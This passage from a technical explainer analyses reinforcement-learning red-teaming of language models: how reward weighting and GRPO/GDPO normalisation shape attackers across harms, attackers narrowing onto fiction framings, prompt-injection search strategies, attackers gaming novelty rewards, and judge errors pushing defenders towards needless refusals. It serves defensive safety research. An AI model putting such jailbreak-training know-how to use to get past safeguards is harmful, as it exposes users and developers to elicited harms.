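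With small groups, the larger problem is that most weapons groups contain no successes. If each attempt has a 1% chance, eight attempts will all fail 92% of the time. Bullwinkel and colleagues set the advantages to zero when every attempt in a group gets the same reward, so such a group has no effect on the update. A weight can't help here either, because 50 times zero is still zero. (Real objectives differ in difficulty, so successes would probably cluster in some groups instead of spreading evenly.)

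One way to make severity count is to include more weapons objectives in each batch, much as Mu and colleagues added self-harm prompts. This takes more computation but gives the attacker more chances to find a rare success. Developers can instead apply the weight after normalisation, using w × A in the update. This takes less computation, but it increases the effect of successes the attacker has already found, including any that the judge has counted by mistake.

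They can also change the normalisation. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) compares three versions of the method. Dr. GRPO doesn't divide by the group's standard deviation, so a severity weight still has an effect. DAPO changes which groups contribute to an update, but that alone doesn't restore the weight's effect. *ViRA* analyses another option, dividing every advantage in the batch by the same number. The weapons groups then keep their larger rewards relative to the toxicity groups.

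### Normalising each score separately

Weights do matter under GRPO when a judge scores every answer for several harms and adds the results, but their effect can change abruptly. If a group contains only answers A and B from the earlier table, their totals are 0.9 and 0.3w, where w is the weapons weight. For any w below 3, A has an advantage of 1 and B has −1, so a weight of 2.9 has the same effect as a weight of zero. For any w above 3, the advantages are reversed. The effect is more gradual in larger groups, but *MO-GRPO* (2025) proves that rescaling the separate rewards can reverse which of two outputs GRPO prefers.

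A score with a large range can also dominate the others. Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026) point out in *CorrGRPO* that the variance of a summed reward (the square of its standard deviation) includes the variance of every part, plus terms for how the parts vary together. In their worked example, one of three rewards accounts for 91% of the total. A severity weight of 50 multiplies the variance of a weapons score by 2,500. If the weapons score varies even slightly within a group, the resulting σ could make differences in toxicity almost irrelevant.

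*Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization* (GDPO), the method that Liu and colleagues developed at Nvidia, changes the order of operations:

1. For each score separately, subtract the group's mean and divide by the group's standard deviation.
2. Multiply each normalised score by its weight and add them up.
3. Subtract the mean of these sums across the whole batch and divide by their standard deviation, so that adding more scores doesn't make the updates larger.

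Their example has two attempts and two yes-or-no rewards, so each attempt has a total of 0, 1 or 2. The totals are 0 and 1 in one group and 0 and 2 in another. GRPO gives both groups the same advantages, −0.7071 and 0.7071. Liu and colleagues use the sample standard deviation, which makes these values smaller than the 1 and −1 above. GDPO also gives −0.7071 and 0.7071 to the first group, where the attempts differ on only one reward. In the second group they differ on both, and the two normalised scores add up to −1.4142 and 1.4142. These figures leave out the third step. An answer that insults someone and reveals their address would therefore get a stronger training signal than one that only insults them.

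Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026), in *BalCapRL*, extend the argument to scores that can take any value. If the other attempts in a group stay the same, GRPO gives two answers with the same total the same advantage, even if their individual scores differ. GDPO usually gives them different advantages, but not always. For example, suppose three attempts score 1, 1 and 0 on one reward and 0, 0 and 1 on the other. With equal weights, GDPO gives all three an advantage of zero, because the normalised scores are exact opposites and cancel out. This contradicts Liu and colleagues' suggestion that the advantages would be non-zero.

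Whether developers should want this extra distinction depends on what their weights mean. If they believe that 0.3 on weapons is as bad as 0.9 on toxicity, two answers with equal weighted totals should get equal treatment. But GDPO applies the weights to standard deviations instead of units of harm. In the group with answers A and B, each normalised score is 1 for one answer and −1 for the other, so B overtakes A once the weapons weight exceeds 1. In an ordinary sum, the weight would have to exceed 3. Developers who kept a weight of 2 when switching to GDPO would unintentionally reverse the ranking.

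Separate normalisation can also magnify noise from a judge that rarely reports harm. According to *ViRA*, when one attempt in a group of N scores differently and the rest score the same, its advantage is √(N − 1) in size, however small the difference. In a group of eight, a weapons score of 0.01 among seven zeros gets an advantage of about 2.6, the same as a score of 1. In an ordinary sum with modest weights, differences in the other harms would usually outweigh a score of 0.01.

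Researchers have seen this effect in other uses of GRPO. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) describes agents that received a small extra reward for predictions. In groups where every attempt had failed, normalisation cancelled the small coefficient on that reward and produced advantages with magnitudes between 5 and 9. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026), on recommendation systems, finds that a suggestion backed by one of 40 people can get the same advantage as one backed by all 40. One training run diverged, but another with an added length control did not, and the paper calls the problem a worst case. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves more generally that, other things being equal, halving the variance of the rewards doubles the minimum noise in an update. GDPO performs the same division on every score, so any harm whose judge gives scores that vary little could cause this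 problem.

In the previous section's invented example, most of the weapons successes the judge reported were false alarms. A false alarm that is the only reported success in a group of eight still gets the full advantage of 2.6, and a severity weight applied after normalisation would increase that advantage further.

Plain GRPO can also amplify noise, as Chen, van Krieken and colleagues (2026) explain in *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning*. If two scores tend to move in opposite directions, their total may hardly vary, and dividing by its tiny standard deviation inflates the remaining differences. GDPO avoids this because it never divides by the spread of the total within a group. Chen and colleagues handle scores that are nearly the same throughout a group by adding a small constant to the denominator, but this works only if the constant is large compared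 with the noise.

The experimental evidence for GDPO is mixed. Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to call software tools, with five runs of each method. GDPO averaged 32.8% accuracy and 80.7% correct formatting, compared with 30.2% and 76.3% for GRPO. They also tried GRPO without division by the standard deviation, one of the changes that would preserve a severity weight. It reached 29.3% accuracy but 0% correct formatting. Hu, Jing and colleagues compared GDPO and GRPO on programming tasks and found them within 0.2 percentage points of each other at three of four model sizes, with GDPO 1.6 points ahead at the largest. Liang and colleagues found almost no difference in usefulness and harmlessness.

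Bullwinkel and colleagues provide the most relevant test, because they used GDPO to train attackers and defenders. They compared it with a weighted sum of rewards, training with three random seeds for each method. The table gives the attack success rate against the defender on four sets of harmful prompts, with the standard deviation across seeds.

| Test | With GDPO | With a weighted sum |
|---|---|---|
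| HarmBench | 4.9 ± 1.2% | 5.9 ± 5.0% |
| WildJailbreak | 21.8 ± 5.4% | 30.4 ± 14.9% |
| DAN | 22.9 ± 5.8% | 27.3 ± 4.3% |
| WildGuardTest | 1.9 ± 0.6% | 2.1 ± 1.4% |

All four averages are worse with the weighted sum, but the ranges overlap. The 8.6-point difference on WildJailbreak is slightly smaller than its standard error of about 9 points, with three seeds per condition. Starting from an untrained attacker instead of a trained one raised the WildJailbreak rate even more, to 32.1%.

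The rewards in this experiment also didn't represent different harms. The attacker's rewards covered elicited harm, prompt quality and, for attackers that reason before answering, the reasoning. The defender was rewarded for safety on harmful requests and helpfulness on harmless ones, and each group used only one of these rewards. Normalising rewards separately within a group makes no difference when there is only one, so much of GDPO's effect on the defender probably came through the attacker. In this system, the attacker tended to settle on a narrow set of framings anyway. The experiment gives some evidence that normalisation affects robustness, but nobody has yet run the equivalent test with toxicity, weapons, copyright and privacy as the separate rewards.

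### Trade-offs that a weighted sum can miss

Even if the weights work as intended, a weighted sum can't select every reasonable compromise. Suppose training could produce any of three models, with these invented attack success rates:

| Model | Toxicity | Weapons |
|---|---|---|
| P | 2% | 10% |
| Q | 10% | 2% |
| R | 7% | 7% |

No model beats another on both harms, so all three lie on the *Pareto front*. But R never has the lowest weighted sum. With equal weights, P and Q each total 12 and R totals 14. P has the lowest total when toxicity gets more weight, and Q does when weapons gets more. If R's rates were both 5%, its equal-weight total would be 10, the lowest of the three.

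On a graph with one harm on each axis, models with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line. Minimising the sum selects the model whose line is closest to the origin. That model can be P or Q but not R, because R is on the far side of the line joining P and Q from the origin. Minimising the larger of the two rates selects R, because its larger rate is 7%, compared with 10% for P and Q.

Missing R may not matter if only average rates count. A company could send half of its conversations to P and half to Q, for an average of 6% on each harm, which is better than R. But R may be safer against an attacker who can keep starting new conversations until one reaches the model that is weaker against the harm in question.

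Studies of *multi-task learning*, in which one model learns several tasks at once, suggest that dents of this kind are seldom the main problem. *AutoScale* (2025) acknowledges that weighted sums miss some trade-offs but cites large experiments in which they match or beat more elaborate methods. *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?* (2022) found that a sum with suitable weights matched specialised methods on a range of language and vision tasks. It also warned that some reported gains came from comparisons with poorly tuned sums. *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (Kurin, De Palma and colleagues, 2022) reported similar results in both supervised and reinforcement learning, using an unweighted sum with standard techniques to stabilise training.

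These findings are a good reason to try a well-tuned sum before anything more complicated. They don't carry over directly to adversarial training, where the attacker changes the tasks as the defender learns. Tuning the sum also requires a target, so someone still has to decide how much toxicity they would accept for a given reduction in help with weapons.

Tuning the weights also takes many training runs. With four harms, developers could fix one weight at 1 and try five values for each of the others, which would take 125 runs. If they applied the weights before GRPO's normalisation, and each group targeted only one harm, those runs would differ only by chance.

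## What the attacker learns to pursue

How the weights affect an attacker depends on whether it picks the harm itself. Some attackers can write any prompt and earn a reward for whatever harm the judge finds in the answer. Others receive a harmful request and decide only how to disguise it. Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) sort earlier methods this way in *CoFiBreak* and point out that when an attacker picks its own targets, a measure of variety counts both changes of subject and changes of tactic. DeepMind's 2022 attackers wrote their own questions, while Bullwinkel and colleagues assign their attacker every request.

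### When the attacker picks the harm

On average, an attempt at a harm earns its weight times its success rate, w × p. If q is the share of attempts that the attacker devotes to each harm, then:

average reward = q₁w₁p₁ + q₂w₂p₂ + q₃w₃p₃ + q₄w₄p₄

The shares add up to 1, so moving attempts to the harm with the largest w × p always raises the average. The best policy puts every attempt there. In the invented example, the rewards per attempt are:

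| Harm | Success rate | Equal weights | Severity weights (1, 3, 2, 50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 40% | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Privacy | 10% | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Copyright | 5% | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Weapons | 1% | 0.01 | 0.50 |

With equal weights, the attacker would pursue only toxicity. With the severity weights, it would pursue only weapons, even though 99 in 100 attempts fail. It would switch when the weapons weight passes 40, where an attempt at either harm earns 0.40 on average. Raising the weight from 1 to 39 would therefore have no effect, but raising it to 41 would move every attempt from toxicity to weapons. The attacker would not attempt privacy or copyright harms under either set of weights.

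Real training is less extreme, partly because it usually penalises the attacker for moving far from its starting model. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2025) writes the usual goal as the reward minus λ times the distance from the starting model, measured by KL divergence. If the penalty applied only to the choice of harm, the best policy would multiply each harm's original share by e^(wp ÷ λ). With equal original shares and λ = 0.1, toxicity would get 91% of the attempts under equal weights. Under the severity weights, weapons would get 66%, toxicity 24%, privacy 9% and copyright 1%.

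The attacker also has to learn by trial and error which harm earns the most reward. If it starts by dividing each group of 16 attempts equally among the four harms, only about one group in 25 will contain a weapons success. The other groups mostly reward toxicity, so the attacker may drift towards toxicity and make fewer weapons attempts before it finds that weapons earn more reward.

When a weapons success occurs, it can have a large effect. In a group with six toxicity successes worth 1 each, one weapons success worth 50, and nine failures, group normalisation gives the weapons success an advantage of 3.9 and each toxicity success an advantage of −0.2. Training would make the toxicity prompts less likely even though they worked. The severity weight cancels when a group covers a single harm, but not here, because it multiplies only one of the 16 rewards.

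Judge errors make this worse. With the invented error rates used earlier and a weight of 50, an attempt to get weapons advice earns about 2.9 on average, compared with 0.39 for toxicity. Most of the 2.9 comes from false alarms, so the attacker could earn a high reward by learning which responses the judge mistakes for weapons advice.

All of this arithmetic assumes that the success rates stay fixed. If the defender's training cut the toxicity rate below 10%, an attacker with equal weights would do better by switching to privacy.

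Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026), in *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, suggest that an attacker trained against a general safety judge may end up eliciting only profanity, even if the judge can recognise other harms. They give this as an untested example. The closest evidence of such drift is probably the DeepMind attacker that kept using the word "invisible", but its only target was offensive language. No published experiment appears to change the weights on several harms and then track which one the attacker moves to.

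Padmakumar and colleagues avoid the problem by naming the goal in every instruction to the attacker, along with a specific example of the goal and a suggested disguise. The goals come from garak, a tool for finding vulnerabilities in language models, and include producing malware and hidden control codes for a computer terminal. Training raised an 8-billion-parameter attacker's average success rate from 34% to 85% on the goals used in training, and from 21% to 29% on held-out goals, which a different kind of judge scored.

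The researchers also report results for each goal separately. These show that some of the held-back goals stayed at zero, which an average alone would have hidden. In those cases, the generated instructions had departed from the behaviour the judge was checking for.

### When developers assign the harm

Assigning a request keeps the attacker on target only if the reward enforces it. Bullwinkel and colleagues score each attack prompt from 0 to 10 for faithfulness to the request (f), compliance with the instructed strategy (c) and coherence (h):

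prompt reward = f × (c + h) ÷ 200

A fluent prompt that asks for something easier than the original request has an f near zero, so it gets almost no reward. The judge also scores the defender's answer against the original request, so an attacker given a weapons request can't score well by getting the defender to produce insults.

Even so, it will learn more about some harms than others. A group has no effect on the update if every attempt gets the same reward. With n attempts, pass-or-fail rewards and a success rate of p, the chance that the results differ is:

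1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Harm | 8 attempts | 16 attempts | 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Privacy | 57% | 81% | 100% |
| Copyright | 34% | 56% | 96% |
| Weapons | 8% | 15% | 47% |

Suppose a batch contains 24 requests for each of four harms, with a group of 16 attempts at each request. About 61 of the 96 groups will carry a signal. Toxicity supplies 40% of those groups and weapons only 6%, although each harm has a quarter of the requests. Some training methods replace the uninformative groups with new ones from the same mix, which avoids wasted updates but would leave these proportions unchanged.

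The imbalance can shrink as the attacker improves. A harm with a 99% success rate gives a signal as rarely as one with a 1% rate, so an attacker that has mastered toxicity learns little more from it. The harder harms then supply a larger share of the signal, if the attacker has made some progress on them.

Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, measured how often groups of 16 pass-or-fail attempts at the same request carried a signal. As the attacker's success rate in training rose from about 4% to 40%, the share of groups with a signal rose from 39% to 89%. The formula gives about 50% and almost 100% if all requests are equally difficult. The measured shares were lower because some requests are easier than others, so successes cluster and more groups have identical results. Tava did not report the share for separate kinds of harm.

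More attempts would help with rare successes, but slowly: half of the weapons groups carry a signal only at 69 attempts per group. Graded scores also help, since an answer that gives away a little can earn more than a flat refusal, but they make no difference if every answer is a flat refusal.

Bullwinkel and colleagues use a prompt reward that can vary even when every attack in a group fails. When they all fail, the attacker learns to write more faithful and coherent prompts, which may be useful later, but learns nothing about what gets past the defender. Bullwinkel and colleagues also train the attacker against a fixed model before the two-sided training begins. When both models started untrained, the defender came to dominate, because deflecting weak attacks is easier than inventing new ones.

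Developers can also use *balanced sampling*, which means controlling how many requests concern each harm. Equal numbers stop a common harm from crowding out a rare one, but toxicity still supplies 40% of the informative groups and weapons only 6%. For each harm to supply the same number of informative groups, 63% of the requests would have to concern weapons, 17% copyright, 11% privacy and 9% toxicity. A batch of 96 requests would then yield about nine informative groups per harm, or 36 in total, compared with 61 under equal sampling. The developers would also have to keep adjusting the mix as the success rates changed.

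### Fewer kinds of attack on the same request

An attacker that can't change its target can still rely on very few tactics. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that their attackers almost always presented a request as material for a thriller or crime novel. They tried two fixes that act on *token entropy*, a measure of how evenly the attacker spreads its probabilities over possible next tokens. One adds a bonus to the training objective when the entropy of an attack's first five tokens gets too low. The other, called OPEFO, rescales the parts of each update that raise or lower entropy so that they balance.

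They trained three attackers for 200 steps each and had them write eight attacks on every test request. To measure variety, they converted the attacks into *embeddings*, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, and calculated the average distance between attacks on the same request.

| Measure | No fix | Entropy bonus | OPEFO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token entropy | 1.02 | 1.60 | 1.17 |
| Average distance between attacks | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.30 |
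| Attack success rate | 83.9% | 73.4% | 83.8% |

The bonus produced a wider range of settings, such as documentaries and training courses, but the attacker still hid the request inside an innocent-looking scenario. It also lowered attack success by about ten points. A slightly larger bonus made the attacks incoherent. Bullwinkel and colleagues conclude that the problem is the choice of strategy, which more random wording doesn't solve.

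Tava set out to reproduce the loss of variety with different models and a stated test for it. A 14-billion-parameter attacker faced Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, for 12 rounds. In each round, the attacker had two updates and the defender had one. The attacker's reward depended only on success. The measure of variety was:

diversity retained = average distance between attacks after training ÷ average distance before training

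The distances are again between attacks on the same request, and Tava averages them over 25 requests that the attacker did not train on. A value of 1 means no loss. Before training, Tava decided to count a run as narrowed only if the value's whole 95% confidence interval was below 0.75 and the attacker had become more successful.

| Run | Diversity retained | First-attempt success before training | First-attempt success after training |
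|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.63 | 4% | 85% |
| 2 | 0.61 | 0% | 58% |
| 3 | 0.63 | 0% | 77% |

All three runs met the test after round 12, but not after rounds 4 and 8. In two of them, diversity first rose well above its starting level, to 1.41 and 1.66, so a very short experiment could have led to the opposite conclusion. Requests framed as fiction or hypotheticals rose from 14% of successful attacks in the first three updates to 63% in the last three.

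Some of the measured loss may be due to length, because the attacks grew longer during training and longer attacks tend to have more similar embeddings. Comparing attacks of similar length gives values of 0.71, 0.68 and 0.72. Tava also decided to stop after seeing the results cross the threshold, which makes the intervals somewhat too optimistic. The agreement between the runs is still fairly good evidence that this kind of training narrows the range of attacks.

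However, these experiments measure the variety of attacks on a given request. They don't show an attacker abandoning one category of harm, such as weapons, for another, such as toxicity, because the attacker had no way to switch. An attacker could still vary its attacks on each request while neglecting a whole category of harm, or it could cover every category with the same crime-novel framing.

### Why the attacks become alike

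The defender could be reducing the diversity of the attacker's attempts, since it learns to block whatever has worked and leaves fewer openings. *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) tested this by comparing ordinary two-sided training with a run in which the defender never changed. A third run halved the attacker's learning rate, which controls the size of its updates.

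| Run | Diversity retained after 12 attacker updates | After 24 updates |
|---|---|---|
| Defender also trained | 0.89 | 0.55 |
| Defender frozen | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Half the learning rate, defender also trained | 0.99 | 0.71 |

The attacks narrowed even against a frozen defender, and sooner, so updating the defender seems to have delayed the narrowing by about six attacker updates. But there was only one run of each kind, and the first two rows already differed by 0.16 after two updates, before their set-ups diverged. The estimate of the delay is therefore much less certain than the finding that narrowing doesn't require a changing defender.

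Tava's records suggest that rewarding success tends to reduce variety, because successful attacks were more alike than attacks in general from the first update. New attacks that resembled an earlier success also worked 10 to 15 percentage points more often than those that resembled an earlier failure.

By the end of the run with a trained defender, more than 80% of the attacks began with the same four words. In the last six updates, attacks with that opening succeeded 62% of the time, and other attacks 52%. So the attacker was dropping approaches that still worked about half the time, because the reward did not encourage keeping them.

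This explanation fits the records, but Tava did not test it by changing the reward to see whether the narrowing stopped. It is also unclear why some attacks had an advantage initially. They may have exploited a real weakness in the defender or a quirk of the judge, which was the same classifier throughout.

If attackers narrow their range of attacks by repeating what has worked, this could affect rare harms most. In the invented example with 16 attempts, 93% of the weapons groups that carry a signal contain exactly one success. The figure is 66% for copyright, 40% for privacy and less than 1% for toxicity. In these groups, an attacker would usually have one success to copy for weapons, compared with about six for toxicity.

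Some evidence counts against giving this too much weight. In the three earlier runs, the share of the positive training signal from groups with one success fell from about half at first to between 2% and 8% by the end, but the attacks kept narrowing. Nobody has compared the narrowing across harm categories. Tava's follow-up also excluded requests about chemical and biological weapons.

The same tendency appears in larger systems. *AUTOPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) reports that OpenAI's red-teaming model GPT-Red settled on a narrow class of strategies when it trained against one defender. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest training attackers against a pool of defenders, which would make it harder for one trick to work against all of them.

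### Filling a grid of harms and styles

Developers can prevent both kinds of narrowing by listing the combinations that an attacker should cover. Rainbow Teaming, a method from 2024, uses a grid with categories of harm along one side and styles of attack along the other. It repeatedly alters existing prompts and keeps the most effective ones in each cell. A prompt that elicits insults can replace a weaker one of the same style, but it can't displace a weapons prompt, however much higher it scores. Developers can therefore decide which prompts to keep without setting how much one harm counts relative to another.

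Wang and colleagues use a similar grid to train attackers. Theirs has 14 harms and 11 styles, or 154 cells, and the harms include hate, privacy, intellectual property and indiscriminate weapons. The styles include role play, slang and a plain request. At each step, training draws a harm and a style, and the attacker writes a prompt to match. The reward is:

reward = P(assigned harm) × P(assigned style) × P(unsafe)

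Each P is a judge's estimated probability. If an attacker is assigned the weapons category but gets a hateful answer, the answer may be clearly unsafe, but the probability of the assigned harm will be close to zero, and so will the reward.

The system divides the styles among four attackers and reassigns each style every 400 steps, favouring attackers that already produce it often. It stores past attacks separately for each cell, so prompts for a hard combination don't compete for space with prompts for an easy one. But all four attackers still work on all 14 harms, so harms where attacks rarely succeed may still provide less to learn from.

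The table shows the share of cells for which each method found a prompt, against three target models.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rainbow Teaming | 40% | 66% | 46% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 58% | 58% | 68% |
| GFlowNets | 74% | 75% | 80% |
| Wang and colleagues' method | 96% | 98% | 98% |

GFlowNets train an attacker to write prompts with probabilities proportional to their rewards, instead of concentrating on those with the highest rewards. Wang and colleagues built their method on GFlowNets, so comparing the last two rows gives a fair idea of what the grid adds. The results are averages over five runs. Their method still did better when another model relabelled the attack styles.

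A cell counts as covered if it contains any prompt, whatever its score, so high coverage doesn't mean that nearly every combination breaks the target. Wang and colleagues also report the sum of the unsafe probabilities over the whole grid. Dividing that sum by the number of filled cells gives averages of 0.69 for Llama, 0.62 for Gemma and 0.86 for Qwen. Most covered cells probably contain effective attacks, but some are likely to contain weak ones.

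The labels also depend on the information available to the judge. Llama Guard, the safety classifier that assigns the harm categories, has no protected texts to compare the target's output with, so it could mark an intellectual-property cell as filled when the target has copied nothing.

A grid also implicitly weights the harms. Each has 11 of the 154 cells, so hate and indiscriminate weapons count equally towards coverage.

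Trying more techniques can mean fewer successes overall. Damianakis and Psounis studied this trade-off in *prompt injection*, an attack that hides instructions in emails, web pages and other material an AI agent reads. They compared two ways of using 529 attempts per test scenario. One kept refining a technique that already worked well, and the other tried every technique on a list before refining the failures.

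| Search method | Scenarios with a successful attack | Techniques that worked at least once, out of 34 |
|---|---|---|
| Refine a strong starting attack | 67.0% | 20 |
| Try every listed technique | 42.9% | 31 |

A developer who looked only at the success rate would choose the narrower search, but its advantage depends on a good starting attack. On a second benchmark, where the starting attack never worked without changes, the narrower search, which refines that attack, broke 12 of 41 scenarios, and the broader search broke 14.

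*ASPIRE* (He, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) also measures coverage, because repeating one weakness can produce a high success rate. It counts distinct combinations of the consequence for the user, the method of injection and where the instruction was hidden. Damianakis and Psounis report that a version of their system that only exploited known weaknesses succeeded in 45.5% of tests and found 24 distinct vulnerabilities, while a version that only explored succeeded in 40.0% and found 81. These studies concern attacks on agents, not toxicity or copyright, but a developer who merges several harms into one success rate could likewise mistake repeated success with one weakness for broad coverage.

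### Rewarding novelty

A grid can include only the tactics that someone has listed. Developers can instead reward an attack for being unlike others, usually by measuring the distance between embeddings. Song and colleagues show why this can go wrong. They compared attack prompts on 50 harmful requests, using *cosine similarity*, which is 1 for embeddings that point in the same direction. With one embedding model and one list of strategies, the average similarities were:

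| Pair of prompts | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| Same request, same strategy | 0.717 |
| Same request, different strategy | 0.649 |
| Different request, same strategy | 0.347 |

Changing the strategy lowered the similarity by 0.07, and changing the request lowered it by 0.37. If an attacker can pick its own targets, it will get most of a simple novelty reward by changing the subject. This might spread its attempts over more harms, but it could also lead the attacker to try many trivial topics within one harm. If the request is fixed, changing the strategy will barely increase the reward.

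Song and colleagues therefore remove the part of each embedding that identifies the request before they measure distance. They also reward attempts that use strategies that are rare within the group. In the simplest case, where every attempt uses a single strategy, the reward is:

strategy reward = −ln(share of the group's effective attempts that use the strategy)

If three-quarters of the effective attempts use fiction and a quarter use role play, each fiction attempt gets a reward of 0.29 and each role-play attempt gets 1.39. Both rewards apply only to attempts that score above a threshold for effectiveness, so the attacker doesn't earn them for original prompts that fail.

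Against the model it had trained on, their attacker succeeded at least once in ten tries on 98.8% of the AdvBench requests. Its diversity score was 2.1 times that of the baseline with the most comparable success rate. Against three newer commercial models, it found 1.6 to 2.0 times as many distinct successful strategies as the strongest baseline attackers. This is good evidence that an attacker can gain variety without losing much effectiveness, at least when developers assign the requests.

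The threshold could be a drawback when harms differ in difficulty. Novelty is measured only against other effective attempts in the same group, so a group with fewer than two effective attempts gets no novelty reward. If only successful attempts counted as effective, groups of 16 attempts in the invented example would contain at least two successes almost every time for toxicity, 49% of the time for privacy, 19% for copyright and 1% for weapons. The novelty reward would help least with the harms that have the fewest known attacks. A lower threshold with graded scores would reduce the problem, but it would also reward more attacks that barely work.

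Attackers can exploit novelty rewards too. Damianakis and Psounis cite work on RL-Hammer, a method for training prompt-injection attackers, in which attackers raised their diversity scores by changing capitalization and adding irrelevant opening words. The attacks still worked the same way. Damianakis and Psounis argue that counting techniques is harder to exploit, since superficial edits don't create a new technique. Attackers can still exploit it, because a language model assigns the labels and an attack that combines several techniques earns several labels at once.

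Adding a diversity reward can also destabilise training. Padmakumar and colleagues had an untrained model write a set of attacks, then rewarded the attacker for writing prompts unlike those. In one set-up, the attacker succeeded slightly less often on the training goals but more often on held-out goals, and its successful attacks became more varied. In another, which had been the best of the set-ups without the diversity reward, training collapsed and the attacker rarely succeeded.

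The two set-ups used different target models, judges and lengths of training, and each result comes from a single run, so the cause of the collapse is unclear. The researchers gave success and diversity equal weight and suggest that further tuning might have prevented the collapse. Their reward also compares new attacks with a fixed set instead of with each other, so an attacker could earn the reward by repeating one unfamiliar trick.

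## What the defender learns to fix

The defender learns mostly from attacks that have worked. If an attacker finds many ways to draw out insults and few ways to get weapons advice, most of the training data will be about insults.

Besides using the rewards and preference pairs described earlier, developers can pair each successful prompt with a safe answer and train the defender to reproduce that answer. The choice of method affects how much of the training goes to each harm.

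### How the training data divides up

In the invented example, 400 of the attacker's 560 successes are toxicity and 10 are weapons advice. If every success becomes one training example, the defender gets 40 examples of toxicity for each example of weapons advice.

In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026) took 5,000 disguised harmful prompts from WildJailbreak, had a Llama model with 8 billion parameters answer each one 64 times, and had three judges vote on whether each answer was harmful. They kept the 2,388 prompts that drew harmful answers sometimes but not always, and paired each with one of the model's own safe answers. Of the rest, 2,607 never drew a harmful answer and five always did, which left no safe answer to copy for those five. They then trained on the half of the kept prompts that had drawn harmful answers most often.

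The table applies these choices to the invented example, assuming 1,000 prompts for each harm, 64 answers to each prompt, and the same success rate for every prompt about a given harm.

| Harm | Every success | Every prompt that works sometimes | Top half of those prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 71% | 29% | 58% |
| Privacy | 18% | 29% | 36% |
| Copyright | 9% | 28% | 6% |
| Weapons | 2% | 14% | Almost none |

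Counting each prompt once makes the shares much more even, since a prompt that works 26 times in 64 counts the same as one that works once. Ranking the prompts favours the easy harms again and removes almost all the weapons prompts.

Ranking them can help, though. When Gupta and colleagues also trained on harmless prompts, the top-ranked half reduced the attack success rate on WildJailbreak to 5.1%, compared with 7.9% for a random half. In a smaller model, the figures were 3.4% and 6.8%. But these are overall rates, which can fall without any improvement on the rarest harm.

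Group normalisation would change the shares again, with toxicity supplying 44% of the total push, privacy 27%, copyright 20% and weapons 9%, based on the earlier calculation of the average push per attempt.

Developers can also keep every success and weight it by severity. Weights of 1, 3, 2 and 50 raise weapons from 2% of the training signal to 38%. That 38% still comes from ten prompts, each counted 50 times, so the defender might learn to recognise those prompts rather than the kind of request behind them. Finding 400 different weapons successes, as many as for toxicity, would take 40,000 attempts.

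The judge's errors also affect what the defender learns. Most of the weapons responses that the judge counts as successful attacks are false alarms, so training the defender to replace them with refusals would teach it to withhold acceptable answers.

### How repairs move from one harm to the next

The data shares change as the defender improves and the attacker switches to other harms. Suppose the attacker always pursues the harm with the highest severity-weighted value, w × p, and the developers always train the defender against that harm. Suppose also that they can lower the success rate for one harm without affecting the others. The values start at 0.50 for weapons, 0.40 for toxicity, 0.30 for privacy and 0.10 for copyright.

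Training first lowers the value of weapons. Once that value reaches 0.40, toxicity is an equally good target, and further training has to lower both together. At 0.30, privacy becomes an equally good target too. The table shows the success rates that remain as the highest value falls.

| Highest remaining value | Toxicity | Privacy | Copyright | Weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 (start) | 40% | 10% | 5% | 1% |
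| 0.40 | 40% | 10% | 5% | 0.8% |
| 0.30 | 30% | 10% | 5% | 0.6% |
| 0.10 | 10% | 3.3% | 5% | 0.2% |
| 0.05 | 5% | 1.7% | 2.5% | 0.1% |

When the highest value reaches 0.10, the developers have not yet done anything about copyright. Its success rate was half that of privacy at the start and is now higher. In general, if V is the highest remaining value:

remaining success rate = the smaller of the starting rate and V ÷ w

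The weights therefore set the ratios between the remaining risks. Once toxicity and weapons have the same value, the toxicity rate stays at 50 times the weapons rate however long training continues. With equal weights, the developers would not start on weapons until the other three rates had fallen to 1%. If the weapons weight were 5,000, they would not start on toxicity until the weapons rate had fallen to 0.008%.

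The defender would fix the harms in the same order if it minimised the weighted sum instead of targeting the worst harm, provided that each round of training cuts the chosen rate by a fixed fraction. If a round halves the rate, training on the harm with the largest weighted value also reduces the sum the most. Bringing that value down to 0.10 would take about 2.3 halvings for weapons, 2 for toxicity and 1.6 for privacy. But if each round removed a fixed number of percentage points, minimising the sum would mean training on weapons until its rate reached zero, then on privacy, copyright and finally toxicity.

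Real training could depart from this arithmetic. The attacker may not find the most valuable target, especially if successes are rare. Fixing one harm may protect against another or undo an earlier fix. Some weaknesses may also be hard to train away. If the weapons rate could not go below 0.6%, its value would stay at 0.30. Weapons would then remain the top target, and training would stall with toxicity at 30% and privacy still at 10%.

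A judge that raises false alarms can cause the same kind of stall. With a 5% false-alarm rate and a weight of 50, the measured value of weapons can't fall below 2.5 even if the defender never gives real help, as long as it keeps giving harmless answers that the judge misreads. The measured value of toxicity is only 0.39, so the developers would never get to it. The defender could lower the measured value of weapons further only by avoiding those harmless answers, most simply by refusing.

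### R2D2 and the attack it trained against

Mazeika and colleagues introduced an early defence of this kind, R2D2 (Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense), along with HarmBench in 2024. The attacker was GCG, which searches for a string of characters that makes the model begin its answer with a particular compliant phrase, called the target text.

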